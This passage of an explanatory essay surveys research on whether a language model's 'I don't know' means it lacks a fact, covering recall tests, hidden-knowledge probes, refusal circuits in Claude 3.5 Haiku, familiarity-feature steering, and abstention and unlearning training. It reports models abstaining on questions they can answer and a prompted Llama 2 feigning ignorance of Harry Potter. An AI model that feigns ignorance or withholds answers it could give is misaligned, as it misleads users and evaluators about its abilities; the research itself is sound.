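Four more questions test *recall*, which is whether the model can produce the fact when someone simply asks. Two of them run in the same direction as the Wikipedia text and two run in reverse, and each direction comes in a formal and a conversational wording. The model counts as knowing the fact only if it gets more than half marks on all four:

∀q ∈ Q(f): g(q) > 0.5

The remaining four are multiple-choice versions of the recall questions. The models answered everything both with and without reasoning, meaning intermediate text written before the answer. The researchers measured encoding only without reasoning, because reasoning might let a model work out a fact it had never stored.

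This definition of "know" is demanding. Someone who can name Tom Cruise's mother but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son does not meet it, although most people would say that person knows who his mother is.

### How to profile one fact

One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of the band Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money. The questions below are slightly shortened from the study, but the answer counts are invented to show how the scoring works.

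1. *Continue the passage.* The model reads that Love and Money formed in Glasgow in 1985, that the founders included three former members of Friends Again, "along with bassist". It continues with "Bobby Paterson" six times and with other names twice. The grade is 6 ÷ 8, or 0.75, so the model encodes the fact. A poor result on the other encoding question wouldn't change this.
2. *Ask for the bassist.* The model names Paterson seven times out of eight when the wording is formal and five times out of eight when it is conversational. Both grades are above 0.5.
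3. *Ask for the band.* Which band did Paterson form with three former members of Friends Again? The model is right twice, wrong four times and says "I don't know" twice. The grader leaves out the last two replies, so the grade is 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33. The model therefore fails to recall the fact directly, whatever it does on the fourth question.
4. *Turn reasoning on.* The model now gets more than half marks on all four recall questions. The profile of this fact is "recall with thinking". If any of the four grades had stayed at 0.5 or below, the profile would have been "recall failure".
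5. *Offer a choice.* The options for the band are Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. This step has no effect on the profile, but it shows whether the model can recognise an answer that it did not recall.

Three other profiles are possible. The model may recall the fact directly. It may neither encode nor know the fact, which is an encoding failure. Or it may answer with reasoning even though the encoding questions gave no sign that the fact was stored. In that case, the model may have worked out the answer, or the questions may have failed to detect the stored fact.

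### What the models had stored

The table gives results for five of the 13 models, as percentages of the facts that the researchers could score.

| Model | Encoded | Recalled directly | Recalled only with reasoning | Encoded but not recalled | Encoding failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
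| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts. Without reasoning, they failed to recall 26 to 34 percent of the facts despite having stored them, and they still failed to recall 11 to 12 percent with reasoning. GPT-5.2 did somewhat worse on both counts. Most of the smallest Gemma model's failures involved facts it had not stored. Each of the three larger commercial models had stored at least 70 percent of the facts it could not produce even with reasoning.

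The two definitions account for part of this gap. A model encodes a fact if it passes either of two tests that give it a lot of help, but it knows the fact only if it passes all four harder tests. GPT-5 failed to recall 35 percent of the facts it had encoded. The figure would still have been 17 percent if the researchers had asked only in the direction of the Wikipedia text, but anyone who quotes the 35 percent should say that it includes the reversed questions.

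The encoding tests could also overstate what models have stored, since a model given a hundred words about a band might guess the bassist's name. The researchers tried to choose answers that nobody could guess from the passage. The smallest Gemma model encoded only 14 percent of the facts from the same passages, which suggests that the answers were hard to guess, though a larger model would be better at guessing. Raising the pass mark from 0.5 to 0.99 also left encoding near its ceiling in the strongest models.

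The facts were fairly prominent and came from an encyclopedia. A model that has stored 98 percent of them may have stored far less about a company's internal records or the parents of a minor actor.

### When recall fails

The models recalled fewer facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages, mainly because they failed to retrieve facts they had stored. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5 percent of the facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5 percent of those from the least visited fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6 percent in the first group but only 63.3 percent in the second. When a model of this strength says "I don't know" about an obscure subject, that may therefore be poor evidence that it never learned the fact.

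The reversal curse persisted in a milder form. GPT-5 answered 83 percent of the direct questions about facts it had encoded and 74 percent of the reversed ones, and 11 of the other 12 models also did worse on reversed questions. But in the multiple-choice versions, nine models did better on the reversed questions and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues conclude that these models have learned the connection in both directions and have trouble only producing the answer. They compare this to the "feeling of knowing" in people, who often predict that they will recognise an answer they can't recall.

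A multiple-choice question is a forced choice, like the one that revealed what the blindsight patient GY could see, and it gives help that an open question doesn't. In the Love and Money example, a model can rule out Friends Again because the question already mentions that band. It may also pick the right name because that name fits best with the other words in the question. But a model that had learned the connection in only one direction should have done worse on the reversed questions even in this format, and none of the 13 models clearly did.

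The researchers compared formal and conversational wordings of the questions in 104 statistical tests and found no significant effect. This is awkward for evaluators, because the natural way to check an "I don't know" is to rephrase the question and ask again. For facts like these, rephrasing would mostly have produced the same failure. Giving the model a list of options or asking the question in reverse would have had a better chance of revealing what it had stored.

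### Why reasoning helps a model remember

Reasoning recovered between 40 and 65 percent of the facts that models trained to reason had encoded but could not recall without it, even though a question such as which bassist helped form Love and Money requires no chain of deductions. Gemini 3 Pro recovered 58 percent of these facts, and GPT-5 recovered 64 percent. For Gemini 3 Pro, the recovered facts made up 14.9 percent of all facts, and those it still could not recall made up 10.9 percent. The gains were greatest where recall without reasoning was weakest. GPT-5 improved by 12 percentage points on direct questions and by 19 on reversed ones, which reduced the gap between them from nine points to two.

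Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations. Reasoning might just make the answers more varied, so that a model that gave the same wrong name eight times would now give the right one once or twice. It might let the model infer the answer from other facts. Or it might help the model reach a fact it had stored, as a person with a name on the tip of their tongue may find it by thinking about where they last heard it.

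More varied answers can't explain the main result, because reasoning also led these models to give the right answer more consistently, and extra variety would have made them less consistent. The evidence against inference is weaker. Reasoning recovered less than 20 percent of the facts that a model had not encoded, which fits the idea that reasoning mainly helps retrieve encoded facts. But as the researchers acknowledge, a model that has not encoded a fact probably also lacks the related facts needed to infer it. They prefer the third explanation partly because the facts are simple enough that they should not require inference.

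The effect may depend on how a developer trained the model. The Gemma models had no special training in reasoning, so the researchers told them to think step by step. With this instruction, the three larger ones were more likely to give at least one right answer out of eight, but they gave right answers less consistently. Other differences between the models could also explain this.

An immediate "I don't know" may therefore accurately describe what a model can produce at once but be a poor guide to what it could produce after a few paragraphs of reasoning. The model may need only more time, like Kate, who knew the date in her history exam but could not recall it with a minute left. The capability depends on whether the evaluator allows reasoning, so the results table should record whether reasoning was allowed.

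### Answers that a model ranks first but never gives

Calderon and colleagues looked only at what models wrote. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) also examined the internal workings of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2). They asked roughly 1,700 questions about who someone had married, who wrote a book, which label represented a musician and which company made a product. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the right one if it was not among them.

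They define knowledge in terms of how a model ranks these answers. A scoring method gives every answer a number, and the model's knowledge of a fact, K, is the share of pairs in which a right answer scores higher than a wrong one:

K = pairs with the right answer ranked higher ÷ all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

External scoring methods use only the probabilities the model assigns to tokens. Internal methods can also use its hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes while producing an output. A model has *hidden knowledge* of a set of facts if an internal method gives a higher average K than every external method, by more than chance would explain.

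The researchers tried three external methods. The first scores an answer by the probability that the model would write it, the second adjusts that probability for the answer's length, and the third uses the probability that the model outputs "yes" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal method was a linear classifier, which multiplies each number in a hidden state by a weight and adds up the results. They trained it on up to 2,000 other questions, with one right and one wrong answer to each. They used only questions the model had answered correctly, so that the classifier would learn to separate right answers from wrong ones and not just questions whose answers the model held from questions whose answers it didn't.

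One of the questions was which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma 2 usually answered "BMW". The table shows the scores for six answers, of which "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" are correct.

| Answer | Probability of writing it | Probability of calling it correct | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
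| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. When the answers are ranked by the model's probability of writing them, "Volvo" ranks above three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none, so K is 3/8. When the model judges each answer, K rises to 5/8. The classifier ranks both right answers above all the wrong ones, so K is 1. "Volvo Buses" never appeared in the 1,000 sampled answers.

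The classifier gave a higher average K than the best external method for every model and every type of question. The average relative gap was 40 percent (for example, 0.7 compared with 0.5), ranging from 14 percent for Llama to 57 percent for Gemma. Llama's gap was small because it was good at judging answers that someone else proposed. An evaluator can therefore recover some of what a model fails to produce without a classifier, by asking the model whether a given answer is right.

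For 56 percent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. These included 9 percent of all questions where the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one once the researchers had added it. The share was 7.2 percent when they counted only cases where the model also gave the right answer a probability below 1 percent. Sampling more answers is a common way to find out what a model can do, but in these cases a thousand samples would have missed information that the model's hidden states contained.

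### Whose knowledge is it?

A classifier may detect information that the model cannot use. The model's hidden states contain thousands of numbers, and a classifier trained on labelled examples may find a pattern in them that plays no part in how the model chooses its words. The model would then be like the patient LF, whose skin responses often indicated the right name for a face when he could not pick it out himself.

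Gekhman and colleagues can answer part of this objection. They removed overlaps between the training and test questions, so the classifier could not simply have memorised the answers. It also had to rank many answers to the same question, which is harder than flagging a single answer as doubtful. This is good evidence that the information came from the model, but it doesn't show that the model could use the information to answer.

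On average, the models answered 21.2 percent of the questions correctly when they gave the most probable token at each step. Accuracy rose to 23.7 percent when the classifier chose from the 1,000 sampled answers, and to 32.0 percent when the researchers also put the right answer on the list. A user who does not already know the answer could not get that last improvement.

Calderon and colleagues suggest a more hopeful reading, in which knowledge that seems hidden is stored and can be recalled in the right context. Their encoding tests partly support this, because a Wikipedia passage was enough to bring out facts that the same models could not recall from a question. The hidden knowledge in Gemma 2 might be of this kind. Knowledge counts as hidden only if the internal method beats every possible external one, but Gekhman and colleagues tried only three, and a better prompt might have closed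 some of the gap. Neither study gave Gemma 2 a passage about Volvo's buses to see whether it would then name the manufacturer.

The two readings have different consequences for an evaluator. If the model gives the answer when it has the right context, it has the capability under those conditions, and a user might supply the same context by accident. If only a classifier can find the answer, the model's "I don't know" is right about what the model can do alone, and the capability belongs to the model and classifier together. That could still concern a developer who has published the model's weights, since anyone with the weights can train a classifier.

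### Few of these failures were statements of ignorance

These studies measured wrong or missing answers, and only some of those were statements of ignorance, such as GPT-4's reply about Mary Lee Pfeiffer. Berglund and colleagues told GPT-4 to say "I don't know" when the answer was unknown, and one of the three examples in their prompt gave that answer. But they counted both "I don't know" and a wrong name as failures, so the 67 percent of pairs on which GPT-4 failed include both in unknown proportions.

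Calderon and colleagues told the models to respond only with the answer, which discourages admissions of ignorance. Their grader classed any "I don't know" as "other" and left it out of the grade, so a model that answered correctly once and said "I don't know" seven times would get full marks for the question. Gekhman and colleagues told Llama and Mistral to try their best but let them write "None" if they could not answer. They did not give Gemma that option. Under their grading instructions for the questions about marriage, any answer that did not refer to a person was wrong, which would include "None".

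So the studies show that a model's failure to produce a fact is weak evidence that the model never stored it. They don't show how much stronger or weaker that evidence is when the model says it doesn't know. Without reasoning, GPT-5 failed to directly recall about 38 percent of the facts, but it had stored seven in eight of those. If it said "I don't know" equally often about all the facts it couldn't recall, seven in eight of these statements would be about facts it had stored. But the share would be much smaller if good training in abstention made it say "I don't know" mainly about facts it had never stored and guess at the rest, as such training might. None of this explains what inside a model leads it to say that it cannot answer instead of giving a wrong name.

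Calderon and colleagues' method could supply the missing figure. An evaluator would let the models answer "I don't know", collect the facts that got this answer, and check how many of them the same models could complete from the Wikipedia passage. Profiling a frontier model on all ten questions costs about $500, and this test would need fewer questions.

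## Michael Batkin: how a model comes to say that it cannot answer

Claude 3.5 Haiku, run as a plain text predictor, completes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When a user asks in a conversation which sport Batkin plays, the model apologises and says it cannot find "a definitive record" of a sports figure with that name. Asked about Michael Jordan, it answers "Basketball".

Pickleball is a guess, and pre-training rewards guesses because a sentence that begins this way nearly always ends with a sport. The apology comes from post-training. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) investigates what happens between the question and the apology inside Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

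A single unit in a language model usually takes part in many unrelated computations, which makes it hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a second model to imitate much of Haiku's processing with 30 million *features*, patterns of activity that often correspond to one recognisable concept, such as Texas. For each prompt, they drew a graph of how the features raised or lowered one another in producing the reply. The second model only approximates Haiku, so each graph is a hypothesis, which they tested by changing the strength of the features in Haiku itself. They estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published, including Batkin's, come from that quarter.

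### An apology that is on by default

The circuit they propose works like this:

1. *The format.* Features that respond to any dialogue between a user and an assistant activate a group of "can't answer" features. The same group is active when the assistant questions a user's premise or says that it has too little information.
2. *The name.* The tokens of "Michael Batkin", together with a feature for first names in general, activate features for unfamiliar names. These strengthen the "can't answer" features.
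3. *The contest.* Features related to sport push towards naming a sport, but the "can't answer" features push harder, and the reply begins "I apologize".
4. *The exception.* "Michael Jordan" activates features specific to Jordan, which activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and Haiku names a sport.

On this account, Haiku apologises unless it recognises something in the question, so it doesn't need to detect that it lacks a fact. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) calls this result counter-intuitive, since one might expect a model to answer by default and stop only when it detects that it lacks one.

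The graph explains only the first token of the apology, so it suggests why Haiku began to apologise but not why it went on to mention a definitive record. That phrase sounds as if Haiku had searched for one, but no step in the proposed circuit searches for facts about Batkin.

To test the circuit, the researchers strengthened the "known answer" and "known entity" features during the question about Batkin, and Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. When they suppressed the "known answer" features during the question about Jordan, Haiku sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

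Strengthening the unfamiliar-name features, however, was not enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues also had to change the features by large amounts, relative to their natural activity, to get interesting effects. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

### A familiar name and a missing fact

When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the researchers on the Anthropic study, it said that it could not confidently name one.

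For Batson, the "can't answer" features were active and the "known answer" features were not. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features, Haiku invented an answer. For Karpathy, several "known answer" and "known entity" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they inhibited the "can't answer" features. When the researchers suppressed these "known" features strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer. Haiku seems to have recognised Karpathy's name, which stopped it from declining even though it couldn't name one of his papers.

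The apology therefore seems to depend on how familiar the name is, while a separate process retrieves the fact. A bookseller who says "We don't have it" whenever she hasn't heard of the author, without checking the shelves, will usually be right, because shops mostly stock authors booksellers know. But she will be wrong when an obscure author's book is in stock, and she may send customers to look for a famous author's book that sold out last week.

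Karpathy's case is like the famous author's. An evaluator who takes "I don't know" as a sign of missing ability is more worried about cases like the obscure author's, and the Anthropic study has no clear example of those. Haiku's reply about Batson would be an example if the model could have completed the title of one of his papers when given the opening words. Such errors are likely if familiarity with a name determines whether the model says it cannot answer, because strong models have stored most facts even from rarely visited Wikipedia pages. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) warns of a related risk that if a system abstains whenever a name seems unfamiliar, it will abstain more often about little-known people and things.

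Jack Lindsey, the Anthropic study's first author, later used this case to separate self-knowledge from introspection. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), a model's description of its own internal state counts as introspective only if it meets four conditions:

- *Accuracy.* The description is true.
- *Grounding.* It depends causally on the state it describes, so it would change if that state changed.
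- *Internality.* That influence runs inside the model. The model doesn't work out its state by reading its own earlier output.
- *Metacognitive representation.* The model represents the fact that it is in that state before or while it reports it.

Haiku's apology about Batkin may well be accurate, but it seems to fail the grounding condition as a report on whether a fact is stored. Haiku would have apologized in the same way if it had stored Batkin's sport but his name hadn't activated the "known entity" features. Lindsey concludes that a model can answer questions about its own knowledge with a separate circuit that models the self, without examining its internal states. This doesn't rule out introspection elsewhere. In the same work, Lindsey planted concepts in the activity of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and the models noticed and named them about 20 percent of the time.

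The self-knowledge assumption requires only that the model be right about its own ignorance, which it can be without introspecting. But the mechanism suggests that errors are likely when the model is familiar with a name but lacks the relevant fact, or the reverse.

### Recognition before assistant training

Anthropic's study followed an earlier one of smaller, openly available models. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Google's Gemma 2 models to complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled an entity "known" if the model got at least two facts about it right and "unknown" if it got all of them wrong. They dropped the cases in between, then searched the models for features that were active for one group and not the other.

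One feature responded to "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", and another to the real names "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine". Both features worked across all four types of entity. The researchers acknowledge that some of their labels may be wrong, since a model can correctly guess a fact about an unfamiliar entity, or fail to recall the particular facts they asked for about a familiar one.

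They then asked the assistant version of the smaller model, which has 2 billion parameters, 100 questions about unknown entities. They also used *steering*, which means artificially adding a feature to a model's activity. Adding the unknown-entity feature made the model decline nearly every question, and could also make it decline a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-entity feature made it invent facts about a player who does not exist. When the researchers changed the weights so that no part of the model could write to the unknown-entity feature, it declined far less often.

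They had found both features in the base model, which suggests that post-training connected an existing sense of familiarity to a new kind of reply. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco, 2026) reports similar evidence from the Pythia base models. Given a real name and an invented one, a simple classifier that read the activity of models with more than 2 billion parameters could pick out the real name more than 90 percent of the time. But the models were still much more likely to give specific completions for the invented names, even when a vaguer phrase such as "his hometown" would have been correct. Haiku's guess of pickleball fits this pattern.

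Two of Ferrando and colleagues' results suggest that the processes may not be fully separate. First, parts of Gemma's later layers retrieve facts by attending to the last token of the name, and they attend more to familiar names. Steering with the unknown-entity feature reduced this attention even when the name was familiar, so recognition may influence retrieval as well as the apology. If so, an unfamiliar name would make the fact harder to produce, and "I don't know" would be a better guide to what the model can say than to what it has stored.

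In the second result, the model leaned towards "yes" when asked directly whether it was sure it knew a given player or film, even for unknown entities. Steering the familiarity features changed this only slightly. The features therefore influenced the model's explicit claims to know something much less than they influenced whether it declined to answer.

### How strong is too strong?

Che and Li (2026) pointed out in *Does the Model Use the Feature?* that steering shows a feature can control a behaviour, but not that the model normally uses the feature to produce it. Adding a large enough vector may set off processes that never run on ordinary questions. Ferrando and colleagues added a very large one, about twice as long as the vector that represented the model's whole state at that point.

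Che and Li first confirmed the original effect by repeating the steering on 400 questions about unknown entities. Abstentions rose from 132 to 316, as judged by another language model that agreed well with human labels in a separate check. The earlier study had counted abstentions by looking for stock phrases, which would have given 369 for the same steered replies.

They then took 400 new questions and set the unknown-entity feature to chosen values at the last token of the name.

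| Value of the unknown-entity feature | Abstentions out of 400 |
|---|---|
| Unchanged (median 4.8) | 148 |
| 15.5, high for an ordinary question | 154 |
| 117.8, as high as in the published steering | 196 |

The feature's value was below 15.5 on about 95 percent of ordinary questions, and the highest was 31.7. Only the extreme value had a clear effect. Setting the feature to the top of its usual range added just six abstentions, which could be due to chance.

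Even that effect was far smaller than the rise from 132 to 316, probably in part because the published steering also acted on every token from the name to the end of the prompt. The comparison within the table is the fairer test of strength because only the value changed.

Che and Li checked whether an edit of natural size could change such a model's behaviour. They used a different internal pattern, one that distinguishes instructions to refuse from instructions to answer. Setting it to its usual value for refusals raised the refusal rate by 29 percentage points on 100 prompts, so their method can detect an effect when there is one.

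They also tested the known-entity feature by asking the model about the same thing under two names. For example, they asked for the genre of the video game Battlefield Play4Free, once by its full name and once as "BFP4F". Across 500 such pairs, the model's accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher with the common name. Copying the model's entire internal state at the end of the common name into the question with the rare name recovered 10.6 points of this gain. Copying only the value of the known-entity feature recovered none of it. The choice of name therefore affected accuracy, as it might for E330 and citric acid, but not through this feature.

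### Installation, removal and rescue

Che and Li's main tests pair a question about a known entity with a similar question about an unknown one, and swap a feature's natural values between them. They applied the tests to Ferrando and colleagues' two features and to a *direction*, the difference between a model's average internal state for known entities and its average state for unknown ones. A direction can capture familiarity even if familiarity is spread over many features.

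Their results for Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 show how the tests work. Llama abstained on 120 of 400 questions about known entities and on 299 of 400 about unknown ones, a natural difference of 179.

- *Installation.* Copy the direction's value from the unknown entity into the question about the known one. Abstentions rose from 120 to 280, which is 160 of the 179, or 0.89. This test measures how far the value is enough to produce the behaviour.
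- *Removal.* Copy the value from the known entity into the question about the unknown one. Abstentions fell only from 299 to 287, which is 12 of the 179, or 0.07. This test measures how much the behaviour depends on the value.
- *Rescue.* Edit an earlier layer to make unknown entities look familiar, which lowered abstentions from 299 to 249. Then restore the original value in the later layer while leaving the earlier edit in place. Abstentions rose to 262, which recovered 13 of the lost 50, or 0.26. This test measures how much of the earlier edit's effect passed through the direction at that point.

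The same fractions for the other cases are:

| What the researchers edited | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma's unknown-entity feature | 0.12 | 0.07 | not run |
| Gemma's known-entity feature | 0.05 | 0.20 | not run |
| Gemma's direction | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Llama's direction | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| 147 grammar features in a small Pythia model | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

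The last row shows a successful case for comparison, using features that encode whether a subject is singular or plural. They account for nearly all of the model's choice between "is" and "are". By contrast, none of the four effects of the two published familiarity features was clearly different from zero. With only 148 pairs of questions, though, the uncertainty is wide, and the unknown-entity feature might account for as much as a third of the difference.

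Ferrando and colleagues' claim that the features track familiarity still holds, since both features separated known from unknown entities in new data. Their claim that strong steering with the unknown-entity feature controls abstention also holds. But the evidence no longer supports the view that either feature alone normally determines whether the model abstains.

The evidence is stronger for the broader idea that some form of familiarity governs the apology. In Llama, installing the familiarity direction almost reproduced the natural rate of abstention, and in Gemma, removing it eliminated more than half of the difference. Removing it had a weak effect in Llama, which may mean that other parts of the model carry the same information and compensate. Editing one token may also be too narrow a test. In Che and Li's experiment with instructions to refuse, removing the pattern at one point lowered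 refusals by 6 percentage points, while removing it at every layer and token lowered them by 45. Ferrando and colleagues altered the weights, which is also a broad deletion, so their result is still some evidence that Gemma depends on the unknown-entity feature.

Che and Li did not test Claude. Anthropic's circuit uses groups of features, and the grammar example shows that a group can pass these tests. But Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that they also relied on strong interventions, so their account needs the same tests at natural values.

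The raw counts also show how strongly an abstention indicates that an entity is unknown to the model, whatever mechanism produces it. Llama abstained on 75 percent of the questions about unknown entities and 30 percent of those about known ones, so an abstention multiplies the odds that the entity is unknown by about 2.5. For Gemma, the rates were 58 and 30 percent, which gives a factor of about 1.9. Some abstentions about known entities may have been correct, since a model can know two facts about a city but not the one needed to answer the question.

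### Models that answer by default

Other models may have the opposite default. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten open models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters. They compared the score of the most probable token that would begin an answer with the score of the most probable token that would begin an abstention:

margin = highest score for starting an answer − highest score for starting an abstention

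The sign of this margin matched what the model then did in 97.6 percent of cases. The researchers then worked out which parts of each model raised or lowered the margin. Parts in the earlier layers moved the model towards answering, and parts in later layers moved it back towards abstaining, often too weakly. On average, the models still leaned towards answering 27 percent of the unanswerable questions, although the margin showed that they had some information about which questions were unanswerable.

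This is nearly the reverse of Anthropic's account, but the two studies differ in their questions as well as their models. Nguyen and colleagues used questions with no definite answer and questions about passages that lacked the necessary information, so familiarity with a name may have mattered less. Models also vary widely in how they answer questions about people. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) asked a panel of models about people and projects of varying fame. Some models often said that they did not recognise a name, especially an obscure one, while others never said so and always produced a confident biography. We therefore can't assume that every model's "I don't know" comes from a default like Haiku's.

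### Training a model to say it

R-Tuning, a method from Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), can train a model to reply "I don't know" to questions it has answered incorrectly. In its main version, the trainer keeps the correct answer to every question and adds "I am sure" if the model answered correctly and "I am unsure" if it did not.

Another version sorts the questions by how much the model's replies vary, without using correct answers. The model answers each question ten times, and the half of the questions with the most varied replies are labeled uncertain. A model that knew most of the answers would still learn to express doubt about half the questions.

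Zhang and colleagues found that the habit carried over to new kinds of question, and they called it a "meta-skill". But a later paper, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), cites evidence that such training generalises poorly across subjects and models, and that further fine-tuning can weaken the habit.

These methods also make models abstain on questions they can answer, a side effect that Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) try to reduce in *GRAIT*. The table shows results, as percentages of the questions, for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects.

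| Version | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.8 | 33.1 | 0.1 |
| Original model, with an instruction to say "I don't know" if it does not know | 50.0 | 17.0 | 33.0 |
| After R-Tuning | 63.9 | 21.6 | 14.5 |
| After GRAIT | 50.4 | 6.9 | 42.7 |

GRAIT removed four fifths of the wrong answers, but also about a quarter of the correct ones. The instruction alone removed just as many correct answers but only half of the wrong ones. An evaluator who adds such an instruction to a prompt, perhaps to be fair to the model, can therefore lower its score by nearly 17 points without changing what the model has learned.

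If each method only turned answers into abstentions, the table also shows how strongly an "I don't know" indicates that the model would have answered wrongly. After GRAIT, the model abstained on 79 percent of the questions it had previously got wrong and 25 percent of those it had got right, so an abstention multiplies the odds that it would have been wrong by 3.2. With the instruction alone, the factor is 1.9. After R-Tuning, it is 8, because the model rarely abstained and mostly did so on questions it would have got wrong.

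These figures probably overstate the loss. MMLU offers four options, so a model guessing at random is right a quarter of the time, and up to 11 of the original 66.8 points could be lucky guesses. A model that stops guessing loses those points without losing any knowledge. On TriviaQA, where the model must supply its own answer, GRAIT lowered correct answers from 66.8 to 55.3 percent and wrong answers from 33.2 to 18.3 percent. But ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions, without any "I don't know" examples, also lowered correct answers, to 60.0 percent. Abstention may therefore account for less than half of the fall.

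### Why the habit spreads to questions the model can answer

Part of the reason is how trainers label the examples. For TriviaQA, Zhu and colleagues had the model answer each question ten times and changed the target answer to "I don't know" if fewer than half of its answers were correct. The model was therefore trained to say "I don't know" to a question it had answered correctly four times out of ten. They also used four "I don't know" examples for every ordinary answer.

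The other part lies in how training changes a model. Each example slightly adjusts the model's weights in the direction that makes its target reply more probable. The gradient, ∇L, describes how the model's error L on an example changes with the weights, and one can estimate the effect of training example x on another question u as

influence of x on u ≈ η ∇L(x) · ∇L(u)

where η is the size of the training step. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on x also makes the target reply to u more probable. Zhu and colleagues estimated how much each "I don't know" example would encourage that reply to questions the model could not answer, and how much to questions it could. The correlation was 0.886. The examples that best taught the model to admit ignorance were mostly the same ones that taught it to deny what it knew. GRAIT gives more weight to examples that have less of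 the second effect, but the researchers conclude that they can reduce over-abstention and not eliminate it.

The choice of ordinary examples also affects how often the model abstains. GRAIT uses the known questions that the model answers most reliably, and the trained model abstained on 42.7 percent of MMLU questions. The figure was 18.1 percent when the researchers picked known questions at random, and 10.7 percent when they used the ones the model answered least reliably. The original model was the same each time, so how readily it came to say "I don't know" depended heavily on which examples the trainer selected.

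Reinforcement learning can make that point explicit. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives a model 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of λ for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering is worth p − λ(1 − p) on average, so it should answer only when

p > λ ÷ (1 + λ)

The threshold is 50 percent with a penalty of 1 and 90 percent with a penalty of 9. A model that learned the 90 percent rule perfectly would say "I don't know" to a question it would get right four times out of five, much like the woman who watches for flashes with a very cautious threshold.

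A separate component can also control when a model answers. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained one to check the answers of Qwen3-14B, a Chinese open model. A filter based on the model's own confidence let through answers to 20.2 percent of TriviaQA questions, and 23.0 percent of those answers were wrong. The trained checker let through 30.9 percent, with 14.5 percent wrong. By these figures, the filter withheld correct answers to at least a tenth of the questions. On another set of questions, NQ-Open, the checker again did better than the filter, but always abstaining would have scored higher than either under the researchers' scoring rule.

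## Models trained to say that they have forgotten

Developers sometimes want a model to say "I don't know" even about facts it has learned, such as a private person's address or the plot of a copyrighted novel. *Unlearning* is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model while leaving the rest intact.

The surest way to produce a model without the knowledge is to delete the material from the training data and retrain from scratch, but this is usually too expensive. Developers therefore rarely have a retrained model to compare with the unlearned one, and the easiest substitute is to ask the unlearned model about the material. *Knowledge Sanitization of Large Language Models* (2023) trained models to answer "I don't know" to questions about chosen subjects, and treated consistent replies as a sign that the method protected confidential information. According to *K-Bench*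 (2026), methods that change a model's weights still rely on the assumption that its answers to a set of questions show well enough what knowledge remains. This is the same inference from "I don't know" to a lack of knowledge, even though developers have now trained the model to give that answer.

A model can say that it doesn't know something even when it still has the information. In an example from *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024), a prompt told a Llama 2 model to feign ignorance of Harry Potter. Given the start of a sentence about Hagrid's love of magical creatures, the model replied that it didn't think it had ever heard of that. The paper lists this reply under "correct unlearning", although the prompt hadn't changed the model's weights or removed anything it had learned.

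### The model that forgot Harry Potter

In *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023), two Microsoft researchers tried to make a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters forget the Harry Potter books. The unlearning took about one hour of processor time, compared with more than 184,000 hours for pre-training.

They did not train the model to plead ignorance. For each token in the books, they estimated what a model that had never read them would have predicted, and trained the model to predict that instead. First they replaced about 1,500 distinctive terms with generic ones, such as "Mystic Academy" for Hogwarts, and recorded the original model's scores for the next token. Then they trained a copy of the model further on the books and marked down any token that the copy favoured more strongly:

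generic score = original score − 5 × (copy's score − original score, if positive)

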